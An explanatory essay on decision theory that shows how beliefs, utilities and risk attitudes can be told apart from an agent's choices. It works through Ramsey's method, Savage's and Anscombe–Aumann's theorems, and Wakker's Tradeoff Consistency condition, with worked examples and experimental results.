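# Identifying an agent's beliefs and risk attitudes separately from its choices

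## How choices could reveal what an agent believes and values

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. One of its oldest problems is how to infer from an agent's choices how likely the agent thinks various events are, how much it values their possible outcomes, and how it treats risk. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to infer the first two in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and economists and statisticians have worked on the problem ever since. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) describe separating an agent's beliefs from its attitudes toward risk as the goal of deriving probabilities from choices.

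Different beliefs, values or attitudes to risk can explain the same choice. Suppose an agent chooses $40 for certain over a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. The agent may think rain is unlikely. Or the agent may think rain is as likely as not, but care more about getting the first $40 than about getting another $60. Or the agent may think rain is as likely as not and value every dollar equally, but dislike taking risks.

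A more exact question doesn't help as much as one might hope. Suppose an observer lowers the sure sum until the agent no longer minds which option it is, and this happens at $25. Three quite different people could give that answer:

- Mara thinks rain has one chance in four and values money dollar for dollar. The ticket is worth a quarter of $100 to her.
- Nils thinks rain has one chance in two, but the value he gets from money grows only with its square root. The square root of 25 is 5, and so is half the square root of 100.
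- Olga thinks rain has one chance in two and values money dollar for dollar. In her decisions, though, a one-in-two chance of the better prize counts for only a quarter.

O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage* gives an everyday example. A roommate turns down a bet on Duke and instead takes a bet on a die that pays $5 more. The roommate may doubt Duke's chances or may desperately need the extra $5. Ramsey compared distinguishing beliefs from values to "separating two different co-operating forces".

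### States, acts and expected utility

Most of the field uses the vocabulary that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage (1972), the second edition, introduces it with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, still unbroken, which will go to waste unless it goes into the omelet.

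| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The two right-hand columns are *states*. A state is a description of how the world might be, complete enough to settle what every option leads to. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage uses four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. An *event* is a set of states. An *outcome* (Savage's word is "consequence") is what the agent ends up with, and it can include anything the agent cares about, such as money, health or the well-being of others.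 An *act*, or *gamble*, is an option that gives a particular outcome in each state, so every row of the table is an act.

An agent *prefers* one act to another if the agent would choose it when those were the only two options. Savage thought it very important that a person's decisions, rather than their answers to introspective questions, settle what they prefer. This makes *indifference* hard to identify, because an indifferent agent still has to pick something. Savage's test is to add a tiny bonus to one act's outcome in every state and see whether the agent then chooses that act. He concedes that the test is slightly circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

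In practice, a single choice also reveals only the agent's top option. Suppose a hot man would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, nobody can find out how he ranked the other two, because he is now about to have a swim and his preferences between them may have changed. Savage credits W. Allen Wallis with a way around this. The man ranks all three, a random draw picks two of them, and he gets whichever of those two he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them as he really prefers them.

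Two numbers come in at this point. The *subjective probability* p(E) is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes the event E to be. The *utility* u(o) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome o. Take an act g that gives outcome o₁ if event E₁ happens, o₂ if E₂ happens, and so on up to oₙ, where exactly one of the events must happen. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, writes its *expected utility* in the standard way:

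EU(g) = p(E₁)u(o₁) + p(E₂)u(o₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(oₙ)

An agent maximizes expected utility if, of any two acts, the agent prefers the one with the larger sum.

Suppose the cook's utilities are 10 for a six-egg omelet, 9 for a six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash, 8 for a five-egg omelet, 7.5 for a five-egg omelet and a good egg lost, 7 for a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash, and 0 for no omelet. If p is the cook's probability that the sixth egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 10p, breaking it into a saucer has 9p + 7(1 − p), and throwing it away has 7.5p + 8(1 − p). A cook who chooses the saucer must have a p between 0.4 and 0.875. This range depends on the assumed utilities, and would change if the cook disliked washing up more.

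*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "If the cook hates washing up more than these numbers suggest, the range moves.")*

### What a utility number means

Choices between sure outcomes reveal only a ranking. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses three holiday destinations as its example: Paris, Rome and a remote village. If an agent likes Paris best and the village least, utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. A utility that only ranks outcomes is called *ordinal*, and any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well.

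Choices involving lotteries reveal more than the order of an agent's preferences. If an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between Rome for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, the utility of Rome must lie exactly 70% of the way up from the village to Paris. This kind of utility is *cardinal*, meaning that the ratios of differences between its values are meaningful, as well as their order. Here the difference in utility between the village and Rome is seven thirds as large as the difference between Rome and Paris.

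The agent's preferences don't determine the zero point or unit of the utility function. If u fits those preferences, so does any au + c with a greater than 0, and no other function does. Utility is therefore called *unique up to a positive affine transformation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give Celsius and Fahrenheit as examples of such scales. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, but the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on either scale.

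Savage's proof uses the same idea as the holiday lottery. Take any three outcomes, one better than the next, and a gamble between the best and the worst. Exactly one chance of winning the best outcome makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. Every utility function that fits the agent must make the middle outcome's utility equal to the gamble's expected utility at that chance. So once an observer has picked utilities for two outcomes, the utilities of all the others are fixed.

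A quantity is *identified* when only one value of it fits the choice data, given the assumed model. An observer who assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and values money dollar for dollar can conclude from the $25 answer that the agent gives rain a probability of 0.25. If the observer doesn't make the assumption about money, Nils fits the answer as well as Mara does, and so do infinitely many other agents with probabilities between theirs. Olga also fits if the observer doesn't assume expected utility.

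More data on an agent's choices can't fully guarantee that the probabilities and utilities derived from them match its actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that an agent could satisfy all of Savage's conditions even if the two were quite unlike, and that another formula might represent the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. The *Notes* still favor the expected utility reading as the best explanation of the choices. That seems a reasonable default, but it depends on a judgment about which explanation is best, which the choices alone can't settle.

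### Ramsey's method

Ramsey proposed to measure belief by assuming, as a law of psychology, that people maximize expected utility. This threatens to be circular, because the observer needs the utilities of the prizes to infer a probability from a bet, but needs probabilities to measure those utilities with gambles. Ramsey avoided this problem by finding one event whose probability the observer can establish without knowing any utilities.

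**Find an even-odds event.** Take two outcomes, b and w, of which the agent prefers b. Offer a gamble that pays b if E happens and w otherwise, and next to it the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If the agent is indifferent, then

p(E)u(b) + (1 − p(E))u(w) = p(E)u(w) + (1 − p(E))u(b)

which rearranges to (2p(E) − 1)(u(b) − u(w)) = 0. The agent prefers b to w, so the second bracket isn't zero, and p(E) must be 1/2. How much better b is than w makes no difference.

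Ramsey required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care about it for its own sake. Rain fails this requirement for a farmer, while a coin toss is more likely to meet it. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (2017), Elliott discusses doubts about this notion and proves a Ramsey-style representation theorem that doesn't need it.

**Compare differences in utility.** Suppose the agent regards a coin as even odds, and is indifferent between a gamble that pays x₁ on heads and x₄ on tails and a gamble that pays x₂ on heads and x₃ on tails. The halves cancel, which leaves u(x₁) + u(x₄) = u(x₂) + u(x₃), or

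u(x₁) − u(x₂) = u(x₃) − u(x₄)

So an indifference between two coin gambles establishes that two steps in utility are equally large.

To measure Nils's utilities, the observer is free to set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The observer then asks what sure sum is as good to Nils as a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. He answers $25, so the step from $0 to $25 adds as much utility as the step from $25 to $100, and u($25) = 0.5. A coin toss between $25 and $100 is worth $56.25 to him, so u($56.25) = 0.75. One between $0 and $25 is worth $6.25, so u($6.25) = 0.25. The observer can keep halving the utility intervals in this way to find more points. Mara answers $50 to the first question, and her u($25) turns out to be 0.25.

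**Read off the probability.** For any event E, find outcomes b, m and w such that the agent prefers b to w and is indifferent between m for sure and a bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise. Then u(m) = u(w) + p(E)(u(b) − u(w)), and so

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

For the rain ticket, b is $100, w is $0 and m is $25 for both Nils and Mara. Nils has a utility of 0.5 for $25, so his probability of rain is 0.5, while Mara has a utility of 0.25 for $25, so her probability is 0.25. The observer can therefore tell that their beliefs about rain differ, even though they gave the same answer about the ticket. If Nils would also accept $56.25 in place of a ticket that pays $100 if his train is on time, his probability that the train will be on time is 0.75.

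The choice of scale doesn't affect this result. If the observer's scale for Nils runs from 5 to 25 instead of from 0 to 1, $25 has a utility of 15, and (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) is still 0.5. The subtraction cancels the zero point and the division cancels the unit, which is why Ramsey could use a utility fixed only up to the choice of zero point and unit.

Olga's choices are harder to interpret. Like Nils, she values the coin gamble on $100 at $25, but she does so because she gives the one-in-two chance of winning a weight of one quarter. An observer who assumes expected utility will therefore credit her with Nils's utilities, getting her probability of rain right but her utilities for money wrong. If the observer already knew her true utilities but still assumed expected utility, they would instead get her probability of rain wrong, reporting it as 0.25. Neth stresses this second error, which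 arises because the betting odds of an agent like Olga depend on both her beliefs and her attitude to risk.

Further questions show that Olga does not maximize expected utility. She values a toss between $0 and $25 at $6.25, and one between $25 and $100 at $43.75. If she maximized expected utility, $6.25 and $43.75 would have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so she would value a toss between them at $25. She values it at about $15.63, and no utility function fits all four of her answers. Nils, by contrast, values the matching toss, between $6.25 and $56.25, at exactly $25.

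Even with agents like Nils, an observer can't apply Ramsey's method mechanically. Neth notes that Ramsey gave no general procedure for finding b, m and w, and that a suitable m exists only if the agent has enough outcomes to choose from.

### Savage's theorem

Ramsey assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. A better approach is to state conditions on preferences that an observer could check, then prove that an agent who meets them acts like an expected utility maximizer. Such a proof is a *representation theorem*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) sorts the early work by what each author assumed. Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities using extra assumptions about utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities and took the probabilities as given. Savage derived both from preferences among acts.

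His result is that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to its zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. In plain words, the main axioms are these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, those shared outcomes make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
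- The agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same whatever event obtains, so that an outcome has the same value in every state.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- The agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
- The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act on any one piece won't overturn a strict preference.

Savage defends the first by reporting that when he catches himself with circular preferences, he feels much as he does when someone shows him that his beliefs contradict each other, and he finds it easy to reverse one of the preferences. The second is his formal version of the *sure-thing principle*. He illustrates it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew the Democrat would, and so should buy it without waiting for the result.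 *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) gives an everyday example, in which someone who prefers reading to jogging both when it is cloudy and when it isn't prefers reading overall.

The axiom about prizes lets an observer infer beliefs from bets. Savage imagines a man who has just taken two eggs, one brown and one white, out of the icebox. An observer offers him a dollar if he picks an egg and it proves good, and promises to exchange both eggs for sound ones whatever happens, so that he has no other stake in the result. If he bets on the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. This would be a poor test if he switched to the white egg when the prize was a penny. Savage thinks switching would be unreasonable, though he allows that for a penny the man might not bother to think.

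Bets of this sort rank events by probability without giving any of them a number. The numbers come from comparing an event with runs of coin tosses. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. If an agent finds some collection of 307 of these sequences no more probable than rain, but finds every collection of 308 more probable, Savage's inequalities put the probability of rain between 306/1,024 and 309/1,024, or roughly 0.30. Longer runs of tosses narrow this range. The agent doesn't have to think the coin perfectly fair, as long as it never finds one collection of sequences more probable than another that has one more sequence.

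Savage worked in the opposite order to Ramsey. He first derived probabilities for all events, then used gambles to determine the size of utilities, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done.

How much this helps in measuring a real agent depends on whether the agent satisfies the axioms. Savage was mainly interested in them as a standard for checking the consistency of his own decisions. He called them "crude and shallow" as a prediction of behavior and admitted that people often depart from them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* likewise finds the argument especially powerful as a norm, under which anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if they held one definite belief. This doesn't imply that an agent who has never heard of the axioms holds such a belief.

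### Adding lotteries with known probabilities

Savage had derived every probability from preferences alone. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much shorter method, which took some probabilities as given and used them to measure the rest. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes the given probabilities as a yardstick.

Their framework uses a horse race to represent events that have no agreed probability, and a roulette wheel to represent chances that everyone knows. Each horse's victory is a state. An act assigns a "roulette lottery" to each horse, so the winning horse determines which wheel the agent spins, and the wheel determines the prize.

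An observer can find the probability an agent assigns to a horse winning by offering a choice between two options. The first pays the best prize if the horse wins and the worst prize if it loses. The second pays the best prize with a known chance q and the worst prize otherwise. The observer adjusts q until the agent is indifferent, and that q is the agent's probability that the horse will win. Because both options offer the same two prizes, their utilities cancel, and the observer doesn't have to measure the utility of any prize in between.

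For the rain ticket, the observer can ask which known chance of $100 is as good as the ticket, instead of which sure sum is. Mara answers 25% and Nils 50%, so the observer doesn't need the long series of coin tosses. Olga also answers 50%, provided that she marks down the wheel's chances in the same way as the chance of rain. Her answer then reveals what she believes, even though she doesn't maximize expected utility.

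Anscombe and Aumann assumed expected utility both for roulette lotteries with ordinary prizes and for roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries. They also assumed that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel or the race comes first, and they added a condition linking the two sets of preferences. Most authors now use a version by Peter Fishburn, which starts from preferences among acts. It requires a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and at least one strict preference. It also requires *independence*: if the agent prefers f to g, the agent also prefers a mixture of f with any third act to a mixture of g with that act in the same proportion. And it requires *monotonicity*: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g. As in Savage's theorem, the preferences then determine one probability function, and one utility function up to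 the choice of zero and unit. Savage's last axiom forces the number of states to be infinite, but here a race with three horses is enough, because the wheel supplies the fine gradations of probability.

This approach requires the agent to accept the wheel's stated chances and treat them in the same way as uncertainty about the horses. Savage had been wary of a step like this, and called even a coin that someone is firmly convinced is fair "a considerable idealization". Many people don't treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Bastianello and Vergopoulos cite the paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, in which people would rather bet on events with known probabilities than on events with unknown ones. Someone with this preference might value a bet that pays $100 if it rains only as much as a 40% chance of $100 on the wheel, and value a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry the same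 amount. The implied probabilities of rain and no rain would then add up to 0.8, but a probability function requires them to add up to one. In 1989 David Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to allow for such agents, and the weights that his theorem assigns to events need not add up to one.

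## Tradeoff Consistency and the measurement of utility

Ramsey's method starts from an event that the agent considers equally likely to happen or not, and Anscombe and Aumann's starts from a wheel whose chances the agent accepts. An observer can also measure utility with an event whose probability nobody knows. Peter Wakker introduced this technique in 1984. Köbberling and Wakker simplified it in *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility* (2004), and showed that, under three background conditions, an agent maximizes expected utility exactly when such measurements never contradict each other.

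### Equal steps in utility from an unknown probability

Their example uses an election. Event A is that candidate 1 wins, and event B is that someone else does. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the two gambles in each of these lines:

(A, $310; B, $0) ∼ (A, $200; B, $100)

(A, $520; B, $0) ∼ (A, $400; B, $100)

In both lines, the gamble on the left pays $0 instead of $100 if B happens. Getting $310 instead of $200 if A happens exactly makes up for this, and so does getting $520 instead of $400. So the two improvements seem to be worth the same to the agent. Köbberling and Wakker call the fixed pair of prizes on B a *gauge*.

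If the agent maximizes expected utility, the algebra bears this out. The two indifferences rearrange to

p(A)(u(310) − u(200)) = p(B)(u(100) − u(0))

p(A)(u(520) − u(400)) = p(B)(u(100) − u(0))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing both by p(A), which only has to be greater than zero, leaves

u(310) − u(200) = u(520) − u(400)

The steps from $200 to $310 and from $400 to $520 are equal in utility whatever p(A) is, so the observer doesn't need to know p(A) to compare them. Their size relative to the step from $0 to $100 does depend on p(A). If p(A) is 1/2, each is as large as that step, and if it is 2/3, each is half as large. The observer can't determine p(A) from the agent's two answers.

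Economists had long distrusted claims about how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and from the 1930s most kept such claims out of their theories. A person may report preferring $100 to $0 more strongly than $1,101 to $1,000, but no choice between sure sums could show this. A gauge gives such comparisons a meaning in terms of choices.

### The condition

For the general definition, let α, β, γ and δ be outcomes. The relation [α; β] ∼ᵗ [γ; δ], with t for "tradeoff", holds if there are an event E, and two lists of outcomes x and y for the remaining states, such that

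(E, α; otherwise x) ∼ (E, β; otherwise y)

(E, γ; otherwise x) ∼ (E, δ; otherwise y)

The lists x and y are the gauge, and E must be an event that can affect the agent's choices. The election answers give [310; 200] ∼ᵗ [520; 400].

A single event and gauge are enough to establish the relation, so another event or gauge could give a conflicting result. Suppose another pair of the agent's answers gave [315; 200] ∼ᵗ [520; 400]. Then getting $315 instead of $200 and getting $310 instead of $200 would both be as good as getting $520 instead of $400, even though the agent prefers $315 to $310. *Tradeoff Consistency* rules this out. Köbberling and Wakker say it holds if "improving an outcome in a ∼ᵗ relationship breaks the relationship" (they write the relation with a star). Because the definition is symmetric, this applies to all four outcomes, and worsening any of them must also break the relation.

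The condition can also be stated directly in terms of preferences. For a full statement, *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions* (Wakker, 2026) recommends a form in which three indifferences imply a fourth. Suppose the agent who gave the two election answers is also indifferent between (rain, $310; dry, $40) and (rain, $200; dry, $90). To satisfy the condition, the agent must then be indifferent between (rain, $520; dry, $40) and (rain, $400; dry, $90). An observer can test this with four questions.

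Olga, who gives a one-in-two chance of the better prize a weight of only a quarter, fails a test of this kind. Her answers about a coin toss include these:

(heads, $130; tails, $0) ∼ (heads, $100; tails, $10)

(heads, $430; tails, $0) ∼ (heads, $400; tails, $10)

(heads, $130; tails, $200) ∼ (heads, $100; tails, $290)

(heads, $670; tails, $200) ∼ (heads, $400; tails, $290)

When the tails payoffs are $0 and $10, getting $130 instead of $100 on heads is as good as getting $430 instead of $400. When the tails payoffs are $200 and $290, it is as good as getting $670 instead of $400. These results conflict because heads is the worse side when it pays $130 and tails pays $200, but the better side when it pays $670 and tails pays $200, so its weight in Olga's decision drops from three quarters to one quarter.

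### The theorem and its proof

Köbberling and Wakker's theorem assumes three things about the agent's preferences. The agent can rank all gambles without going in a circle (weak ordering), prefers more money to less (monotonicity), and doesn't change preferences abruptly when outcomes change slightly (continuity). Given these conditions, the following three statements are equivalent:

- The agent maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function.
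- The agent satisfies Tradeoff Consistency.
- The relation ∼ᵗ is transitive: if [α; β] ∼ᵗ [γ; δ] and [γ; δ] ∼ᵗ [σ; τ], then [α; β] ∼ᵗ [σ; τ].

An expected utility maximizer satisfies Tradeoff Consistency because, for such an agent, ∼ᵗ always means that two differences in utility are equal, and two different sums of money can't both complete the same equation. It is harder to start with an agent who satisfies the condition and construct the utilities. Köbberling and Wakker do this with a method that an observer could use with a real person.

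To build a utility scale with equal steps, an observer chooses an outcome x₀ and a better one x₁, and gives them utilities of 0 and 1. The observer then finds x₂ such that [x₂; x₁] ∼ᵗ [x₁; x₀], and gives it a utility of 2. Repeating this produces a *standard sequence*, a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility. Suppose the observer does this with Mara, who thinks rain has one chance in four and whose utility is linear in money, and with Nils, who thinks rain has one chance in two and whose utility is the square root of the money. The gauge is $0 and $100 if it stays dry.

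| The agent names x so that these are equally good | Mara | Nils |
|---|---|---|
| (rain, x₁; dry, $0) and (rain, $0; dry, $100) | $300 | $100 |
| (rain, x₂; dry, $0) and (rain, x₁; dry, $100) | $600 | $400 |
| (rain, x₃; dry, $0) and (rain, x₂; dry, $100) | $900 | $900 |

x₁ depends on belief as well as utility. Mara asks for $300 partly because she thinks rain is unlikely. But how the steps between answers change in size depends only on utility. Mara's answers are always $300 apart, so her utility is a straight line. Nils's steps grow from $100 to $300 and then $500, so each extra dollar is worth less to him than the one before.

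To fill in the gaps, the observer finds an outcome y halfway between x₀ and x₁, so that [x₁; y] ∼ᵗ [y; x₀], and assigns it a utility of 1/2. For Nils, y is $25. A new standard sequence with steps of this size runs $0, $25, $100, $225, $400, and Tradeoff Consistency guarantees that every second term matches the original sequence. The observer can halve the steps as often as needed, and continuity determines the utilities of the remaining outcomes.

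Once the utilities are known, the observer can find the probabilities as in the last step of Ramsey's method. The probability of an event is the amount of utility that, received for certain, the agent finds as good as receiving one unit if the event happens and none otherwise. It remains to prove that these probabilities add up properly and that the resulting expected utilities rank all gambles as the agent does. Both proofs again rely on Tradeoff Consistency.

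*Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2003) contains a more general version of the theorem, which replaces continuity with two weaker conditions. *Solvability* requires that if one outcome makes a gamble better than some alternative, and another outcome makes it worse, then some outcome makes the gamble and the alternative equally good. The *Archimedean axiom* requires that no standard sequence fits infinitely many steps between two outcomes. Solvability is the only condition in this version that an expected utility maximizer could violate. Continuity needs a continuous range of outcomes, but this version covers, for example, an agent whose only outcomes are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, with two equally probable states and a utility equal to the number.

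They also prove that if at least two states can affect the agent's choices, the probabilities identified from those choices are unique, and utility is unique up to its zero point and unit. If only one state can, utility is only ordinal, because there is no second state to use as a gauge. The theorem therefore doesn't need Savage's infinitely many states or a roulette wheel, but it does need a rich supply of outcomes.

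### How it compares with older axioms

The psychologist Jonathan Baron pointed out that Tradeoff Consistency resembles Savage's postulate P3, which requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever event obtains. Suppose someone would rather have wine if A happens and water otherwise than beer if A happens and water otherwise. An observer can infer that this person prefers wine to beer, and P3 requires the same preference whatever event replaces A and whatever drink replaces the water. Tradeoff Consistency extends this requirement from the order of the outcomes to the size of the differences between them. It is much more demanding than P3, so it can replace several of Savage's axioms.

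Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition is simpler than Tradeoff Consistency, but it is also used for a simpler problem. The observer already knows the probabilities, so finding utilities that fit the agent's preferences requires solving only linear inequalities. If the probabilities are also unknown, each term is the product of an unknown probability and an unknown utility, and the inequalities are no longer linear.

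Several classical results rest on the same idea. In *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, Wakker and Zank (1999) prove that, given weak ordering and monotonicity, Tradeoff Consistency follows from independence, as used in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. It also follows from *additivity*, a condition in de Finetti's theory under which adding the same gamble to both sides of a preference never changes it. In de Finetti's setting, additivity is much stronger than Tradeoff Consistency because it forces utility to be linear. It would rule out the answers in the election example, because subtracting $200 on A from both sides of the first indifference would make $110 on A as good as $100 on B, while subtracting $400 on A from both sides of the second would make $120 on A as good as $100 on B. Wakker and Zank describe probability in these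 theories as an exchange rate for utility between states. If an agent would give up one unit of utility in one state for no less than three units in another, the first state is three times as probable to that agent.

Köbberling and Wakker offer their condition partly as a justification of expected utility. They find it reasonable that if one improvement makes up for the same drawback as another in one case, it should do so in every case. Olga could reply that an improvement matters more to her when it raises the worst result she might get, so how much it counts depends on what the other side of the coin pays. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that anyone who accepts the background conditions must accept both expected utility and Tradeoff Consistency or reject both.

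### The tradeoff method

The observer's questions in the proof can also be used to measure utility in practice. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call this the *tradeoff method*. The event can be one that matters to the person, such as whether an operation succeeds. It can even be described vaguely, as something that will "probably" happen, as long as the person understands "probably" the same way in every question.

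The method also works for many people who don't maximize expected utility. If the event's decision weight s, which may differ from its probability, is the same in every question, it cancels just as p(A) did. Olga's weights depend on which side of a gamble is better, so the observer must choose two gauge prizes that are both below or both above all the outcomes to be measured. With gauge prizes of $0 and $100 if it stays dry, and a starting point of $100 if it rains, she answers $400, $700 and $1,000. These equal steps correctly show that her utility is linear in money, whereas Ramsey's method assigned her Nils's utilities. If the observer starts at $0 instead, she answers $100, $400 and $700, which wrongly suggests that the first $100 adds as much utility as the next $300.

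Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. With the more serious disease, the usual operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one 2 years. With the other disease, the usual operation would give them 6 years, and the participants stated how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. That answer replaced the 6 years in the next question, and so on for four answers. Most participants asked how probable each disease was. The experimenters told them only that about 66% of older people with these symptoms had the serious disease, and that the figure was probably lower for people their age.

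The same people then answered two more usual kinds of question. In one, they named a number of years for certain that was as good as a fifty-fifty gamble. In the other, which only 20 of them answered, they named the chance of the longest lifespan that would make a gamble as good as one of their earlier answers for certain. For an expected utility maximizer, all three methods would give the same utilities. These are the averages for the 41 people whose answers Wakker and Deneffe could use, on a scale from 0 for 6 years to 1 for the last tradeoff answer, which averaged 31.5 years:

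| Utility | Tradeoff method | Years for certain | Chance named for the tradeoff answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 53.5% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 69.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 87.5% |

Expected utility predicts that the two columns of years match and that the chances are 25%, 50% and 75%. The data differ significantly from all six predictions. An observer who relied on the stated chances would conclude that extra years lose their value very quickly, much faster than the tradeoff answers indicate.

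In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about imaginary investments whose returns depended on an election, and 36 of them gave usable answers. Measured by the tradeoff method, utility for money had much the same shape as utility for years of life. The first tradeoff answer lay 23.8% of the way from the starting amount to the last answer for money, and 22.7% of the way for years. But people were more cautious about years than about money in the other two kinds of question. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that this extra caution comes from departures from expected utility and not from the shape of the utility function.

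That explanation fits the results, but the design does not fully rule out others. The tradeoff questions always came first, because later questions used the answers, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference between methods. Another 16 people across the two experiments made all their steps equal. They may have had linear utility or just found an easy way to fill in the form.

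### Testing the condition

One can test Tradeoff Consistency by measuring the same standard sequence with two different gauges. Köbberling and Wakker did this in an informal experiment with fifty-fifty gambles. Starting from 10,000, they found four further amounts, each of which, paired with 1,000, was as good as the previous amount paired with 8,000. After asking other questions to make the answers harder to remember, they measured the sequence again with a new gauge, whose prizes were larger than every amount in the sequence. If Tradeoff Consistency holds, the amounts should be the same both times. The differences were not statistically significant and were smaller than those caused by changes in the wording of the questions.

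They suggest that people depart from expected utility more through basic inconsistencies, such as being swayed by wording, than through violations of conditions like this one. The experiment supports this only weakly, because Olga would have passed. The gauge prizes were below all the measured amounts in one series and above them all in the other, so within each series the same side of the coin always had the better prize. Her answers would have been 31,000, 52,000, 73,000 and 94,000 in both series. A test that could detect her violation needs gauge prizes in the middle of the measured amounts, like the $200 and $290 in the coin example.

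### Comparing choices with direct judgments

Utility measured from choices might still have little to do with how strongly people feel their preferences. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, looked for a connection by measuring both in the same people. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and kept the results of 47. In the tradeoff questions, each gamble gave a one-in-three chance of the amount being measured, and the gauge amounts were 1,000 and 2,000 French francs (about $170 and $330). The students' choices produced a standard sequence that started at 5,000 francs and had six further amounts.

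The judgment questions involved no gambles. Each student named an amount that they preferred to their own first tradeoff answer (8,048 francs on average) exactly as strongly as they preferred that answer to 5,000 francs. They then continued upwards in steps that felt equally large. If felt strength of preference matches utility, this sequence should agree with the one from the tradeoff questions.

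| Step | Tradeoff choices (francs) | Direct judgments (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was significant (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211), but all five were in the same direction, and the last was about 12%. Abdellaoui and colleagues think the students may have given too much weight to the starting step when judging the later ones, which would stretch the sequence without much affecting the shape of the utility function.

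The students might also have used the same rule of thumb for both kinds of question. To check this, the experimenters asked 34 of them what sure amounts they considered as good as various gambles. When the better prize had a one-in-three chance, the resulting utilities agreed with those from the other two methods. When it had a two-in-three chance, an analysis based on expected utility gave clearly different utilities. The students valued a two-in-three chance of their sixth amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise, at an average of 13,329 francs, but expected utility predicts their fourth amount, about 18,000. The discrepancy disappeared once the analysis gave a two-in-three chance a weight of 0.51, a typical figure from earlier research.

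These results make it more plausible that a utility function derived from choices describes something the person feels. But the payoffs were imaginary, and the correction used the same weight of 0.51 for everyone. The agreement was also shown only for group averages, because the individual data were too noisy to tell whether any one student's two sequences matched.

### How errors build up

Each answer in a standard sequence becomes part of the next question, so mistakes carry over. If someone names $450 instead of $400 for x₂, the observer looks for x₃ from the wrong starting point. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that if the errors in separate answers are independent and of similar size, the error in the ninth value is about three times that in the first, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of answers. A bias that always pushes answers the same way grows faster,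 in proportion to the number of answers.

An observer can reduce the error from chaining by measuring some steps again with a different gauge, by working down from the top as well as up from the bottom, or by using a larger gauge that spans two steps at once. Asking for a probability instead of an amount avoids chaining, but the answers then depend on how the person treats probabilities. Chaining also prevents the observer from choosing where the sequence ends. In the life-duration experiment, four people were excluded from the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to be their fourth answer.

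### What weaker versions still deliver

A weaker form of Tradeoff Consistency preserves part of the result. Wakker notes that if the condition applies only to comparisons made on the same event, it often guarantees only a sum of separate utility functions, one for each state. An observer can then find equal steps in utility within a state but can't compare steps across states, and so can't separate probabilities from utilities unless outcomes have the same value in every state.

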